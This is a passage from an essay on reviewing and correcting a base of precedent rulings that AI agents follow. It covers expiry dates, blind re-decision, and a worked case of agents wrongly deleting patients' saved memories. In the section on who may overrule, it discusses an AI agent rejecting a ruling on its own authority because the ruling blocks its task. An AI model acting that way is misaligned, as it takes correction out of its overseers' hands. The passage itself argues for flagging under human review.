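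n = √(2c / (r × h)).

If a review costs $1,000, the chance is 5% and the harm is $10,000, the best interval is two years. If the harm is four times as large, the best interval is one year. A new ruling needs an earlier first review because it may have been wrong from the start.

An early review date also limits entrenchment. In the earlier example, where the ruling became harder to change over time, a review after five years would have come too late. People who know the date in advance will also rely less on the ruling.

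But reviewing every ruling takes a lot of work. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models courts that save effort by investigating some cases fully and applying precedent mechanically in others. In the model, the law ends up as a mix of efficient and inefficient rules, and it is less efficient where deciding a case takes more effort relative to the harm a mistake would do. Expiry dates don't remove this work. A reviewer with 500 rulings to renew by Friday will probably renew nearly all of them without much thought, and each renewal will then look like new support for the ruling.

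Certain events can trigger a review of the rulings that most need attention. For example, reviewers might have to re-examine a ruling when twenty later rulings depend on it, when several adjudicators have distinguished it, or when people start using saved memories for something new. Someone should also check a random sample of deletions, because the people harmed may not know what happened and so won't complain.

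Tether includes a simple trigger of this kind, which withdraws a verdict whenever there is a newer version of something the verdict depends on. In Wang and colleagues' main test, this withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still right. Rechecking such a verdict didn't stop Tether from withdrawing it again the next time the agent needed it. A precedent base should record when a review upholds a ruling, so that the same event doesn't keep reopening it.

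### Deciding old cases again without the old answer

A reviewer is less likely to renew a ruling out of habit if she doesn't know what it was. Schauer's evidence on anchoring suggests that telling her to ignore the old ruling would not be enough. The base's maintainers could instead give her the facts of the old case, hide the result and every ruling that cites it, and ask her to decide.

If five people do this independently and each is right two times in three, the majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 67% for one person. The 79% is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right, which are 80/243, 80/243 and 32/243.

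But the old ruling is still evidence. If the first adjudicator was as reliable as each of the five, a three-to-two vote against her becomes a three-to-three tie when her ruling is counted. The table shows how sure a court should be that she was wrong.

| New votes against the old ruling | Chance that the old ruling is wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 94% |

A bare majority is therefore too little to justify overruling if changing the rule has any cost.

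The gain disappears if all five people lack the same crucial fact. Suppose none of them knows that saved memories can hold medical instructions, so each is right only one time in three. The majority will be right 21% of the time, which is worse than one of them deciding alone. Someone who decides later, when more is known, and is right 90% of the time will do better alone than a majority of five people who are each right two times in three. So the review has to come after people have had time to learn more, and the reviewers need that new information.

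They also need the original evidence, so they should be able to open the memory itself. If the case file describes the memory only as "a file", five new adjudicators will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

Blind reviewers also miss anything the first adjudicator understood that they don't. To recover it, they could decide blind, then read the original reasons and record whether they have changed their minds. Five people's time is expensive, so this would suit a sample of rulings and those that many later rulings rely on.

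### Starting again from principles

If much of the base looks unreliable, its owners could discard it and have adjudicators decide new cases from written principles. A partial comparison is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

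Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the revision was not really a fresh start. The strictest prohibitions did not change, and the order in which a model should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users stayed essentially the same. The Spec is also a set of written guidelines rather than rulings, so we can learn little from its revision about what happens when someone discards hundreds of decided cases.

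Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A precedent base is useful mainly for its hard cases, and discarding it would lose them. The principles may be no easier to get right. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance for writing these specs and list eight open problems.

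A restart can easily make things worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no rulings are wrong, and adjudicators working from the new principles would get 15% of cases wrong. Starting again would leave 150 mistakes instead of 100. The first of the new rulings would also have extra influence over later ones.

A better use of the principles is to decide the old cases again and compare the answers. If the old and new mistakes are independent, the answers will differ in 220 cases, including 85 of the 100 old mistakes. Reviewers could then concentrate on those 220. They would miss the 15 cases in which both answers are wrong, and many more if the old and new adjudicators tend to make the same mistakes.

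### Who may overrule

When a ruling fails a review, a small panel, separate from whoever made the ruling, could decide whether to overrule it. Ordinary adjudicators could follow, distinguish or criticize rulings but not overrule them, which would keep the precedent base from changing direction with every new adjudicator.

An AI system should be able to flag a doubtful ruling but not set it aside on its own authority. The same model may decide thousands of cases, so a mistaken decision to abandon a ruling would spread much faster than one judge's refusal to follow precedent. An agent that is short of storage and has a task to finish could also be too ready to reject a ruling that prevents it from finishing. Park and colleagues found that models often give up a correct answer after losing only one of the reasons for it.

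OpenAI takes a similar position on instructions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, its Spec warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI, including those in the Spec. A model should say when it disagrees with a decision and still support human oversight.

The case for giving AI systems more discretion is that people may ignore the flags. An 1855 Louisiana decision barred people from recovering damages for mental anguish over an injury to someone else. Appeals courts criticized the rule, and litigants repeatedly asked the state's supreme court to reconsider it, but it declined. In 1989 an appeals court refused to follow the rule in *LeJeune v. Rayne Branch Hospital*. The supreme court agreed the next year and overruled the 1855 decision. Algero notes that it did not say whether the lower court had been entitled to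 disobey. If the lower court had followed the rule, it might have lasted much longer.

Following a precedent can also lead to its correction. In 2002 the same appeals court followed a supreme court precedent it disagreed with, and the supreme court overruled that precedent the next year. Flagging works if someone with the power to overrule reviews the flags, so the panel should have to answer every serious flag by a deadline.

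Agents could also have a limited power to pause. Suppose a wrongful deletion costs $2,000 and holding a memory for two days costs $10. A pause is then worthwhile if the deletion has more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The pause must end when the panel answers, because an agent that could pause forever would in effect have the power to overrule.

This compromise will sometimes be too cautious. If models become clearly better than the panel at spotting bad rulings, making them wait will do more harm and the argument for discretion will be stronger. But people would need to establish that the models are better by checking how often their past flags were right.

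### Correcting the storage ruling

Researchers have tested parts of such a correction in AI systems, but the rest are still proposals.

| Step | How far it has got in AI systems |
|---|---|
| Flagging conclusions whose support has failed | Tested on agents' memories, not on human rulings |
| Keeping superseded entries as history | Tested on 100 constructed cases |
| Forcing a review after an event | Tested in a simple form in Tether |
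| Waiting for independent agreement | Proposal |
| Expiry dates | Proposal |
| Blind re-decision | Proposal |
| Letting a model flag a ruling but not overrule it | Part of OpenAI's stated aims for its models |
| Repairing past acts and honoring running promises | Proposal |
| Testing whether a model has dropped the old rule | Tested for facts withdrawn during a conversation, not for overruled rulings |

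Suppose 40 rulings depend on the storage ruling, and agents have deleted 5,000 saved memories because of them. An agent opens a memory before deleting it and finds a patient's request to reorder medicine, so it pauses and flags the ruling. The panel has someone check the backups of 200 deleted memories, and six held instructions that people relied on. That suggests about 150 among the 5,000, though the true number could be from about 55 to 320. The panel tells agents to archive memories instead of deleting them until it has decided.

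Five new adjudicators then receive the original case without its result. They open the backup of the first memory and find that it too held a patient's instructions. All five would have refused the deletion, and reading the first adjudicator's reason doesn't change their minds, so the panel overrules her decision. Under the new rule, an agent must check what a memory contains and may delete it only if nobody still relies on the contents or everyone relying on them has agreed.

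The panel should mark the old ruling as superseded before anyone corrects its record. Otherwise, under the reason model, the correction could make the ruling more binding.

The program next flags the 40 dependent rulings. Reviewers keep 14 that had another good reason, such as an empty memory, and replace the old reason with that one. They mark 20 as superseded, so the system no longer retrieves them as precedents and they can't outweigh the corrected rulings. The remaining six, which had extended the idea of "only a file" to things like shared calendars, need new decisions. Someone also searches the base for rulings that use the same reasoning without citing the original, since missing links were Tether's main weakness.

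Nobody should penalize agents or their operators for deletions that have already happened, because the rulings allowed them. But under the new rule, the operators should restore the deleted memories where backups exist and contact patients whose instructions may be lost.

Some commitments are still in effect when the rule changes. Operators should cancel any scheduled deletions, because waiting loses very little. A company that sold cheap storage on the assumption that agents would clear it every night could have 60 days to change its contracts, as long as it archives the memories in the meantime. The patients' requests are also commitments, and someone should confirm each one before restarting it, because a prescription from two years ago may no longer be safe.

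Finally, the developers have to check that the model's behavior has changed. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. For the storage rule, developers could give the model 300 new requests to delete memories that hold instructions people rely on. If it deletes none of the memories, its true failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%.

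Developers should also test the model on memories it may still delete, since a model that now refuses every deletion has not learned the new rule either. Other test requests should use different wording or bring up storage in the middle of a longer task. If the old ruling was part of the model's training, developers may need to train it further and repeat the whole test. They should keep the 5,000 old deletions out of the next model's training data, or label them as decisions made under an overruled rule, and then test that model too.
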